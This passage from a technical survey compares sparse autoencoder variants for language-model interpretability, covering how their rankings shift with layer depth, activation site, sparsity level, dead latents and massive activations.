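To find single-token latents, Cho and colleagues looked for dictionary directions that match one token's embedding much better than any other token's. They then deleted each latent's contribution wherever it was active:

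x′ = x − h v

Here h is the latent's value and v is its dictionary direction. The damage is the resulting change in the token's logit, which is the model's raw score for the token before conversion to probabilities. The control was deleting other latents with similar activation strength. Deleting single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more than the control in 178 of the 208 layers tested.

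In the Gemma models, the damage grows with depth. These are the average logit changes in the first and last quarters of the layers:

| Model | Family | First quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | −0.010 | −0.043 |

Deleting a latent from an early layer affects the output less than deleting one from a late layer, but it disturbs the intervening layers 4 to 16 times as much. Later layers can transform or compensate for the loss of an early latent, while a late latent acts almost directly on the output.

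The depth pattern is different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the damage peaks at layer 1, with a logit change of −1.83, and shrinks to −0.11 by layer 30. The difference could come from the language model or from the SAEs, because Llama Scope is the only SAE family tested on that model.

In the table, the two families rank in the same order in the early and late layers of each model, but the order differs between the models. Gemma Scope latents do more damage in Gemma-2-2B, and BatchTopK latents do more in Gemma-3-1B. This reversal may not be due to the language model, because the Gemma Scope SAEs for the two models probably differ in design. The original Gemma Scope covers only Gemma 2, so the Gemma-3-1B SAEs presumably come from its successor, Gemma Scope 2. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes those as JumpReLU SAEs trained with an additional Matryoshka loss.

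A second measure gives a different result. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of BatchTopK and Gemma Scope latents that represent the same token at the same layer, then measured how far the token fell in the model's ranking of possible tokens. Overall, it fell 278 places for BatchTopK and 196 for Gemma Scope, but in layers 0–18 it fell 324 and 112 places, respectively.

If these figures are averages over the pairs, and at least 39% of the pairs come from layers 0–18, Gemma Scope latents must do more damage in the later layers. The second condition very likely holds, since layers 0–18 are 19 of the 25 layers compared. The order of the two families may therefore reverse with depth on this measure, although Cho and colleagues describe the late layers only as converging. But the families differ in width and training as well as in variant, so a reversal wouldn't show that the ranking of BatchTopK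 and JumpReLU depends on the layer.

### The recipe can matter more than the variant

In a smaller test in the same study, Cho and colleagues compared community TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, all with about 18,000 latents and the same treatment of dictionary directions. Across 142 matched tokens, deleting a JumpReLU latent moved the token down 311 places on average, compared with 200 for TopK (p = 0.036). In the larger comparison, the JumpReLU family had done less damage than the BatchTopK family. BatchTopK and TopK differ, but they are similar enough to suggest that the variant alone doesn't explain the larger result.

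The community JumpReLU SAE caused more damage than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAE at the same layer. Median damage on a log₂ scale was 2.06 for the community SAE (about a 4.2-fold change) and 0.51 for Gemma Scope's (about 1.4-fold). The units differ from those of the TopK comparison, but the gap between these two recipes looks considerably larger than the gap between variants, and the statistical evidence for the recipe gap is much stronger (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁵).

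Cho and colleagues suggest that Gemma Scope's latents do less damage because their dictionary directions have length one. This constraint could only have that effect by changing what the SAE learns, because doubling the length of a direction v and halving its activation h leaves h v unchanged. The two SAEs also differ slightly in width, and Cho and colleagues list the scale of training as another possible cause.

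The layer 1 test also doesn't settle whether TopK or JumpReLU latents matter more, because the order within that layer depends on the measure and on L0. Measured by logits at an L0 of about 25, deleting a TopK latent does nearly four times as much damage as deleting a JumpReLU latent (−0.152 against −0.039). At an L0 of about 100, the two are close (−0.036 for TopK and −0.043 for JumpReLU).

Released SAEs usually come with one recipe per variant, so a gap between two releases combines the effect of the variant with the effect of the recipe. The effect of the recipe can also change with depth. Suppose that variant A would beat variant B by 0.03 at every layer if both followed the same recipe. If A's published recipe reduces that lead by 0.01 at layer 5 and by 0.05 at layer 20, A's release leads by 0.02 at layer 5 and trails by 0.02 at layer 20, even though A would lead at both layers under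 a shared recipe.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) may contain a real example of a ranking that differs between layers. It introduces the Matched Filter SAE, which learns a linear transformation of the activations together with the dictionary, and compares it with released SAEs at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. On sae-probes, at a width of 32k and an L0 of 40, a released Matryoshka SAE scored about the same as the Matched Filter SAE at layer 12 and higher at layer 20.

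The ranking appears to change with depth, but the new design may need more training at layer 20. Noroozi and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 29 million tokens, and the Matryoshka SAEs had different data and a different token budget. On SAEBench's sparse probing, the new design outperformed Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs at both layers.

SAEBench's own SAEs avoid the problem because they share a training recipe, but they cover only one layer of each model. In the 16k SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that single-token latents made up 0.92–0.99% of all latents in the TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, and about 0.4% in the Gated and P-anneal SAEs. The detection method can't select more than 1% of a layer's latents, so the agreement among the first five is less informative than it seems.

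### How SAEBench scores drift with depth

Holding the SAE family fixed shows how much the scores themselves depend on the layer. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied what happens to SAEs when someone removes part of a language model's weights. For comparison, they also ran SAEBench metrics on the intact Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE at each of its 26 layers. These are the average scores for the intact model:

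| Metric | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Variance explained | 0.898 | 0.876 | 0.868 |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.171 | 0.305 | 0.389 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.027 | 0.042 | 0.068 |

SCR and TPP more than double between the early and late layers, while reconstruction gets slightly worse. SCR ranges from 0.116 at layer 4 to 0.425 at layer 20. This difference of 0.309 is larger than Matryoshka's 0.172 lead over BatchTopK on Gemma, measured with 20 latents.

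Scores can change between layers without changing the ranking. If one variant scores 0.17 at layer 5 and 0.43 at layer 20, and another scores 0.12 and 0.37, both variants' scores rise a lot but their order stays the same. Gemma Scope has only one variant, so these results can't show whether another variant's score would change by the same amount, or whether the ranking would change. They do show that comparing one variant at layer 5 with another at layer 20 would be meaningless.

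Score drift between layers can still make a ranking harder to measure. Chanin's threshold for a reliable difference in SCR with 10 latents was 0.031, measured at layer 12. It may differ at other layers, but if it holds, one SAE would have to score about 27% higher than another to exceed it at layer 4, and only about 7% higher at layer 20. Variants that seem tied in an early layer may therefore differ by too little to detect there.

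Some of the drift may come from differences between the SAEs rather than from depth. Gemma Scope's SAEs don't have the same L0 values at each layer. At a width of 16k, Noroozi and colleagues list values of 22, 41, 82, 176 and 445 for layer 12, and 22, 38, 71, 139 and 294 for layer 20. A difference in L0 might help explain why Gupte and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.134 at layer 13 and only 0.033 at layer 14. A drop that sharp between neighbouring layers is hard to explain by a gradual change in how the model represents spelling.

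### Why concept metrics depend on the layer

SCR, TPP and sparse probing work only where the model represents the labelled concepts, and that depends on the layer. An early layer may not represent a concept yet. For example, the sentiment of "not a bad film" depends on several words, and the model needs attention layers to combine them. Latents in early layers often represent individual words instead. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the single-token latents that Cho and colleagues found from activation patterns were in layer 0.

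In a late layer, the model may already have converted a concept into a next-token prediction. For example, it may no longer need to represent that a text is about France once it predicts "Paris". Gao and colleagues therefore trained SAEs three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected layers to contain many features without being specialized for next-token prediction.

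*Less is Enough* (2026) gives the same reason for choosing layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over layer 24. Layer 16 did 3.46% better on toxicity detection, and its SAE had a lower reconstruction loss than the one at layer 8. But the best layer depends on the concept. Gupte and colleagues' SCR scores stay near 0.4 from layer 20 to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, so information about profession and sentiment seems to remain accessible in those layers.

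A ranking reversal on one of these metrics in an early layer is therefore weak evidence about the variants. Scores can be erratic when a concept is weakly represented, as with Pythia-160M. One can check for this by training classifiers on the raw activations at each layer and comparing the variants only on concepts that the classifiers detect well at every layer.

### Whether the right L0 depends on the layer

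Even a comparison with one recipe and matched L0 could mislead if the correct L0 differs between layers. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, which depends on how many features are typically active at once. If L0 is too low, an SAE can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together.

Suppose an SAE can use only one latent per token, and the activations contain two perpendicular features of strength 1. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, and both occur together on another 40%. A latent that points along the first feature gives no error when that feature is alone and a squared error of 1 when both are present, so it contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to the average error. A latent that points halfway between the two gives a squared error of 0.5 when the first feature is alone and none when both are present, so it contributes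 only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Training therefore favours the latent that mixes the features.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE that learned mixed directions had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. Ranking variants by reconstruction at a low L0 can therefore favor an SAE that learned the wrong directions.

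Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a suitable L0 in language models using sparse probing and the average overlap between dictionary directions, which tends to rise when latents mix features. Probing performance peaked at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs trained at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and at layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU.

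These results give no sign that the suitable L0 differs between layers 5 and 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't expect other layers to behave differently, but they tested only a few. The overlap at layer 5 was also nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so this measure could miss a moderate difference between layers.

For variants trained with an L1 penalty, L0 can differ between layers even when the training settings are the same. If activations double in size, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same λ gives a higher L0 unless the training recipe rescales the activations. Activations tend to grow with depth. The squared error of Gupte and colleagues' SAEs rises from 0.14 at layer 0 to 29.9 at layer 25, although the share of variance explained falls only from 0.95 to 0.86.

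Tuning each layer separately can also produce very different L0 values. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), the ReLU SAEs selected for layers 2, 4 and 6 of a protein model had L0 values of 335, 252 and 727.

L0 affects the ranking as well as the scores. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly on sparse probing at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds let each latent stay close to its own correct firing rate. If another layer needed a much lower L0, a comparison at an L0 of 200 could favour JumpReLU only because 200 was too high for that layer. Comparing the variants over a range of L0 values at each layer would reveal this.

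## Comparing the ranking on residual, MLP and attention outputs

SAEBench trained all its own SAEs on the residual stream, so it can't show whether Matryoshka or BatchTopK keeps its rank at an MLP or attention output. Most of the evidence on activation sites comes from the two 2024 papers that introduced Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Both cover SAEs trained at all three sites, but they mainly measure reconstruction. Because they predate BatchTopK and Matryoshka, their results can show whether a ranking of variants carries over between sites, but not which variant to use now.

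### Gated against ReLU

For the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated and ReLU SAEs at all three sites in five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B, 27 settings in total. They also trained both types on a one-layer model, GELU-1L, but only on the neurons inside its MLP. Because each Gated training step takes more compute, they compensated by making the ReLU dictionaries 50% larger (in most settings, about 197,000 latents against 131,000).

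At a given L0, the Gated SAEs reconstructed better than the ReLU SAEs in nearly every setting. The paper mentions one exception among Gemma's MLP and residual sites, probably the MLP output of layer 27. At that site, with an L0 of about 20, the ReLU SAE recovered 95.1% of the loss and the Gated SAE 94.1%, but more than 94% of the latents in both were dead.

Two of Gemma's attention sites don't allow a useful comparison. At layer 27, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 0.0 recovered 121% of the loss. The SAEs' training text differed from the text Gemma had learned from, and replacing this attention output with its average improved the model's predictions, so an SAE that discards the signal scores very well. At layer 13, setting the attention output to zero raises the model's loss by only 0.014, so tiny fluctuations look like large differences between SAEs.

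Gated SAEs outperform ReLU SAEs by more at some sites than at others. The table shows how much each SAE adds to the language model's loss, at one layer of each model and at similar L0.

| Model and site | L0 (ReLU, Gated) | Added loss, ReLU | Added loss, Gated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, residual | 43, 38 | 0.433 | 0.246 | 43% |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, MLP | 22, 22 | 0.0117 | 0.0100 | 15% |
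| Pythia-2.8B, layer 16, attention | 21, 21 | 0.0097 | 0.0063 | 35% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, residual | 28, 28 | 0.486 | 0.251 | 48% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, MLP | 25, 24 | 0.0252 | 0.0177 | 30% |
| Gemma-7B, layer 20, attention | 19, 19 | 0.0065 | 0.0040 | 38% |

In both models, the gain is largest on the residual stream and smallest at the MLP output. Pythia's other four layers also show the smallest gain at the MLP output when L0 is between about 15 and 50. At layer 16 of Pythia, a ReLU SAE on attention needs three times the L0 of a Gated SAE to recover as much loss (63 versus 21). At the MLP output, it needs about twice the L0 (80 versus 38).

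Shrinkage explains only part of this pattern. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured it with a ratio that is 1 when reconstructions have the right size and below 1 when they are too small. For the ReLU SAEs in the table, the ratio at the residual, MLP and attention sites is 0.98, 0.90 and 0.81 in Pythia and 0.88, 0.87 and 0.76 in Gemma. Shrinkage is worst at attention, which may be why Gated gains more there than at the MLP output. But it is mildest on the residual stream, where Gated gains most. In GELU-1L, the researchers froze a trained ReLU SAE and corrected only the size of its latents' values, which closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE.

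Dead latents may explain some of the rest. In the Pythia rows, about 30% of the ReLU SAE's latents were dead at the residual and attention sites, compared with 0.2% at the MLP output. The most extreme case is Gemma's residual stream at layer 27, where the ReLU SAE recovered 47% of the loss and the Gated SAE 85% at similar L0. Fewer than 2% of that ReLU SAE's latents were alive, so the gap mostly reflects a failed training run. A better ReLU recipe, like the one SAEBench later adopted, might shrink the Gated SAE's lead at the sites where it looks largest.

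The study also tested whether Gated's latents are easier to interpret at some sites than at others. Raters judged 57 matched pairs of latents at each site, scoring each latent 0 (not interpretable), 1 (maybe) or 2 (interpretable). Gated led by 0.40 points at MLP outputs (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.63). It led by 0.05 at attention outputs and trailed by 0.07 on the residual stream, but both intervals include zero. Gated's interpretability advantage is therefore clearest at the site where its reconstruction gain is smallest. The evidence that the sites differ is borderline (p = 0.047), and the raters knew when they were looking at Gemma's attention latents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that reconstruction and interpretability change together across sites.

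### JumpReLU against Gated and TopK

The JumpReLU paper (Rajamanoharan et al.) compared three variants at all three sites, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point all had converged. The TopK SAEs were trained with the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents.

JumpReLU reconstructed better than Gated and at least as well as TopK at every site and layer. Its lead over TopK may be slightly clearer on MLP and attention outputs, where the paper's captions describe it as consistently better, than on the residual stream, where they describe it as equal or better. The main text calls the results at the three sites similar, though, so any difference must be small.

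These nine settings are the best available evidence that a reconstruction ranking can hold across sites, because the three variants shared most of their recipe. The order of JumpReLU and TopK seems to vary more between studies than between sites. On the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, SAEBench ranked TopK ahead of JumpReLU at an L0 below about 100, the reverse of the order in the JumpReLU paper. JumpReLU beats Gated in both studies, so that result seems more reliable.

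Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three variants similarly interpretable. Automated interpretability scores for 154 SAEs also differed little between variants, but they were lowest at layer 20 and at the attention site. Comparing one variant's attention score with another's residual score would therefore favour the second simply because of where it was measured.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured how evenly the active latents share their influence on the model's prediction. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs gave nearly the same result everywhere except on the residual stream after layer 31. They warn against drawing conclusions about quality from this measure.

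### A test with ambiguous words

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs distinguish different meanings of the same word. It uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half (outer space and a gap between teeth, for example). A good SAE should have the same most active latent on the word when the meaning is the same, and a different one when the meaning changes.

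They report two main scores. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the top latent changes. The F1 score combines recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that keep the same top latent) with precision (the share of pairs with the same top latent that really do have the same meaning):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At layer 4 of GPT-2 small, ReLU had the best F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. This reverses the usual reconstruction order, but the comparison is weak evidence against the newer designs. The TopK SAEs had 96, 192 or 384 active latents, and 384 is half the length of GPT-2 small's activation vectors. Minegishi and colleagues varied each design's own settings instead of matching L0 across designs. By default, they also trained the SAEs on sentences from the same dataset as the test.

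F1 also has a high baseline. An SAE that always has the same top latent for a word, whatever the word means, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. An SAE that gets 70% of each kind of pair right scores only 0.70.

In a separate experiment, Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs on the three sites of the same layer with the same L1 penalty. The residual and MLP SAEs had higher F1 scores, and the attention SAE had much higher specificity. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention helps to tell meanings apart, which is plausible because attention brings in the surrounding words that determine which meaning applies. But they also found that an SAE with random activations reaches the highest possible specificity, because its top latent nearly always changes. The attention SAE's low F1 score suggests that its top latent often changes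 even when the meaning doesn't, and it may be responding to the surrounding words instead.

The study never combines the two experiments, so it doesn't show whether ReLU would also beat TopK on attention outputs. The comparison of sites may also be unfair, because the shared penalty doesn't guarantee similar L0 values.

### Attention outputs use fewer dimensions

There is a physical reason to expect trouble at attention outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions the activations at each site effectively use. They found the directions along which the activations vary and calculated each direction's share p of the total spread (the sum of the standard deviations). The effective rank is then

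effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6, because one direction dominates.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank of attention outputs is about 60% of their number of dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer, keeping the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output is enough to recover 99% of the model's loss. The same recovery requires 95% of directions for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

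Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as universal, and attention outputs do have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every model they list. The residual stream is less predictable. These are the effective ranks at a middle layer, as a share of vector length:

| Model and text | Attention | MLP | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
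| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 59% | 85% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 44% | 58% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, so someone working with a Qwen model can't assume the residual stream is the easy site.

Low effective rank goes together with dead latents. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and counted the latents that never fired in 10 million tokens:

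| Layer and site | Dead at L0 of 32 | Dead at L0 of 64 | Dead at L0 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Latents probably die on attention outputs because a new SAE starts with random directions, many of which point largely into dimensions where attention outputs hardly vary. Those latents get small values and rarely make the top k. A latent that never makes the top k gets no training signal from the main loss, so it stays dead. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, and effective rank can't fully explain it. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, but at an L0 of 32, 46% of latents are dead at layer 15 and 0.3%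 at layer 23.

Changes to the training recipe can prevent most dead latents. At layer 15 and an L0 of 50, plain TopK left 16,144 of 32,768 latents dead. Adding the usual auxiliary loss reduced that to 55. Wang and colleagues' Active Subspace Initialization, which starts the dictionary inside the dimensions that the attention output uses most, reduced it to 4. The normalised squared error fell from 0.334 with plain TopK to 0.322 with the auxiliary loss and 0.317 with Active Subspace Initialization.

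At an L0 of 40, the new starting point cuts the error by 7%. That is modest for an SAE that regained half its dictionary, but it is large enough to change a ranking. In Bussmann and colleagues' test on Gemma's residual stream, BatchTopK's error was also about 7% lower than Matryoshka's at that L0. On attention outputs, a researcher who compared plain TopK with a variant well protected against dead features could easily mistake the effect of the training recipe for a difference between the variants.

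The same fix worked for JumpReLU SAEs that were sparse from the start of training, but it did little for JumpReLU or TopK SAEs that began dense and gradually became sparse. Wang and colleagues found that the directions drift back out of the useful dimensions during a long dense phase.

Reconstruction error on attention outputs is very repeatable, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002 or less across three random starts. One training run per variant may therefore be enough to rank the variants by reconstruction at this site. The other metrics have no comparable estimate of variation there.

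These findings don't apply directly to the attention results in the Gated and JumpReLU papers. The SAEs in those papers were trained on the outputs of the attention heads before the final linear map, and Wang and colleagues found that this map is a major source of the low effective rank. Training on the vector that attention adds to the residual stream is therefore a harder problem than either paper tested.

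### Which variants each site should favour

These differences between sites suggest some predictions about the ranking, but none of these studies tests them by comparing the current variants across sites.

Variants without protection against dead latents should do worse on attention outputs. Plain TopK should rank lower there than on the residual stream, but adding the auxiliary loss should reverse most of that drop. Wang and colleagues' results support both predictions for TopK alone, but they didn't rank it against other variants.

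BatchTopK and JumpReLU should perform better relative to TopK at MLP and attention outputs than on the residual stream. A single layer may add a lot on one token and almost nothing on the next, while the residual stream always carries the accumulated output of earlier layers. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can adapt by varying the number of active latents per token, which TopK keeps fixed. The JumpReLU paper uses slightly stronger wording for MLP and attention outputs, which is weak support for this prediction.

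**Matryoshka should help most on the residual stream.** Its nesting protects general concepts from being split into specific ones, and the residual stream accumulates both kinds from all earlier layers. A single MLP might write only the specific concepts, which would leave less for the nesting to protect. But Matryoshka could help just as much on a layer that writes a whole family of related concepts.

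Density could also reduce Matryoshka's lead at attention outputs. Bussmann and colleagues suspected that Matryoshka did worse at high L0 in their chess model because the model's vectors had few dimensions. If the effective number of dimensions matters, the problem should appear at a lower L0 on sites with a lower effective rank. In Pythia-160M, it should appear first at the attention output, where an L0 of 160 is 37% of the effective rank, compared with 24% in the residual stream. In Qwen3-4B, the residual stream has the lower effective rank, so the order should be reversed. Comparing Matryoshka and BatchTopK at several L0 values on both sites of these two models would test this.

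### What the public collections chose

The large public collections each use one variant at all three sites. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, and Llama Scope uses TopK SAEs converted to JumpReLU, with k lowered gradually during training. According to Wang and colleagues, all of the Llama Scope SAEs they analysed have about 33,000 latents and an L0 of 50.

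These choices are weak evidence about which variant is best at a site, since using one variant everywhere also simplifies training. Comparing Gemma Scope with Llama Scope doesn't help much either. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses MLP SAEs from both, but the Gemma SAEs have an L0 close to 100, about twice Llama Scope's, so a difference between them could come from the variant, the sparsity or the language model. The attention SAEs also work on different vectors, since Llama Scope uses the output of the final linear map and Gemma Scope uses its input.

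MLPs can also be studied with transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. Lieberum and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, and these raised the model's loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did. They say this could be because JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, or because of mistakes in the code. If the first explanation is right, a ranking of SAE variants at the MLP output would not carry over to transcoders for the same layer.

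### Which SAEBench metrics work at the other sites

The way each SAEBench metric works shows what would have to change at the other two sites.

| Metric | Use at MLP and attention outputs |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | works, but only for comparisons within one site |
| Automated interpretability | works unchanged, since it needs only texts and latent activations |
| Sparse probing | works for concepts that a classifier can detect in the site's raw activations |
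| Feature absorption | needs a first-letter probe trained at the site, and a layer that writes spelling information |
| SCR and TPP | need classifiers trained at the site, and concepts that the layer itself writes |
| RAVEL | needs a check that the site can change the model's answer |
| Unlearning | needs the same check |

Scores from different sites aren't comparable. Loss recovered, for example, is scaled by how much the loss rises when the site's activations are set to zero. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by 17.05, compared with 0.146 for the MLP output and 0.030 for the attention output. An SAE that adds 0.003 to the loss would therefore score 99.98% on the residual stream, 98% on the MLP output and 90% on the attention output. Within one site, loss recovered and added loss always rank SAEs in the same order, so the scaling affects only how large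 the gaps between them look.

Scores on sparse probing, absorption, SCR and TPP depend on what the layer contributes. By layer 12, the residual stream may contain a clear signal for a person's profession that was added at layer 8, even if the MLP output of layer 12 does not. As with early layers, the comparison should include only concepts that classifiers on the raw activations detect well at every site.

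RAVEL and unlearning have a different problem, because they require the SAE to change the model's answers. Suppose someone copies latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" at a single MLP output. The residual stream still carries the information that earlier layers added about Paris, so the model will probably still place Paris in France. An intervention that has no effect scores 0 for changing the intended attribute and 1 for preserving the others. RAVEL averages the two scores, so every SAE variant would tie near 0.5.

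Before testing any SAE with RAVEL at such a site, one can check whether the site is worth testing by copying the whole raw vector from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the model's answer doesn't change, no SAE trained there can change it by copying a few latents, and the test must use another layer or intervene at several layers at once. For unlearning, the equivalent check is to replace the site's whole output with its average on the dangerous-biology questions and see whether accuracy falls.

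## Activation properties that change which variant wins

SAE variants can rank differently in two settings because the activations differ, and each design suits some kinds of activations better than others. For example, *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that TopK implicitly assumes every concept spans the same number of dimensions, because it uses the same number of latents for every input. ReLU and JumpReLU instead assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest.

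That argument is hard to apply to a new layer because nobody knows the shape of its concepts beforehand. The share of variance that lies along a single direction is much easier to measure. In many language models, almost all of the variance lies along one direction, and this affects some variants much more than others.

### One direction can hold almost all the variance

Language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few entries of the activation vector on a small number of tokens. They tend to occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is a common attention sink. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), massive activations become more pronounced as models grow.

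A few outliers can dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose 1% of tokens have vectors that all point the same way and are 30 times as long as the rest. They contribute about 0.01 × 30² = 9 units of variance, compared with about 1 unit from all the other tokens. About 90% of the variance then lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured how much of the variance in the middle-layer residual stream the first principal component (PC1) explains in ten models. The share ranged from about 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

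The models' next-token predictions depend on PC1, but it carries little information about the text. Fixing the PC1 component at its average raised Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four text tasks, those given only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy, compared with 79–86% for those given the full activation. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

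### Why a high reconstruction score can hide a large error

An SAE's reconstruction error can be split into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, which Delisle and Tan call content. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up:

total squared error = squared error along PC1 + squared error in content

Let V be the total variance and w₁ be PC1's share of it. PC1 then has a variance of w₁V, and content has a variance of (1 − w₁)V. Each part's FVU is its squared error divided by its own variance, so the errors are w₁V · FVU_PC1 and (1 − w₁)V · FVU_content. Dividing the sum by V gives

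FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so content FVU should be about 1 / 0.00112 ≈ 893 times total FVU. The measured ratio is 891.5. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1.

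The table shows the same calculation for more of the models, using TopK SAEs with an L0 of 64.

| Model | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
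| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAEs have the best total FVU in the table but the worst content FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the worst total FVU.

Within one setting, PC1's share is the same for every variant. If all the variants reconstruct PC1 equally well, total FVU and content FVU therefore give the same ranking, although the gaps in total FVU are much smaller. The problem arises when the variants differ slightly on PC1. Suppose w₁ is 0.99 and two variants score as follows:

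| | FVU on PC1 | Content FVU | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.00399 |
| Variant B | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.00398 |

Variant A misses 30% of the content and variant B misses 20%, although both explain 99.6% of the total variance. Reporting content FVU alongside total FVU would reveal this difference.

### Why TopK can rebuild PC1 in many ways

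Massive activations also affect which latents an SAE learns. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and an SAE has to reconstruct the activation (6, 0). Each of these solutions is exact:

| Directions of the active latents | Value of each latent | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 5 | 10 |

Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct a signal that lies along one direction, and that two such SAEs can use almost completely different latents. For example, a horizontal signal can be reconstructed by a single horizontal latent or by two latents whose vertical parts cancel. If k is at least 2, TopK doesn't favour any of these solutions, so the random initialization can decide which one the SAE learns. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because that solution has the smallest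 sum of latent values.

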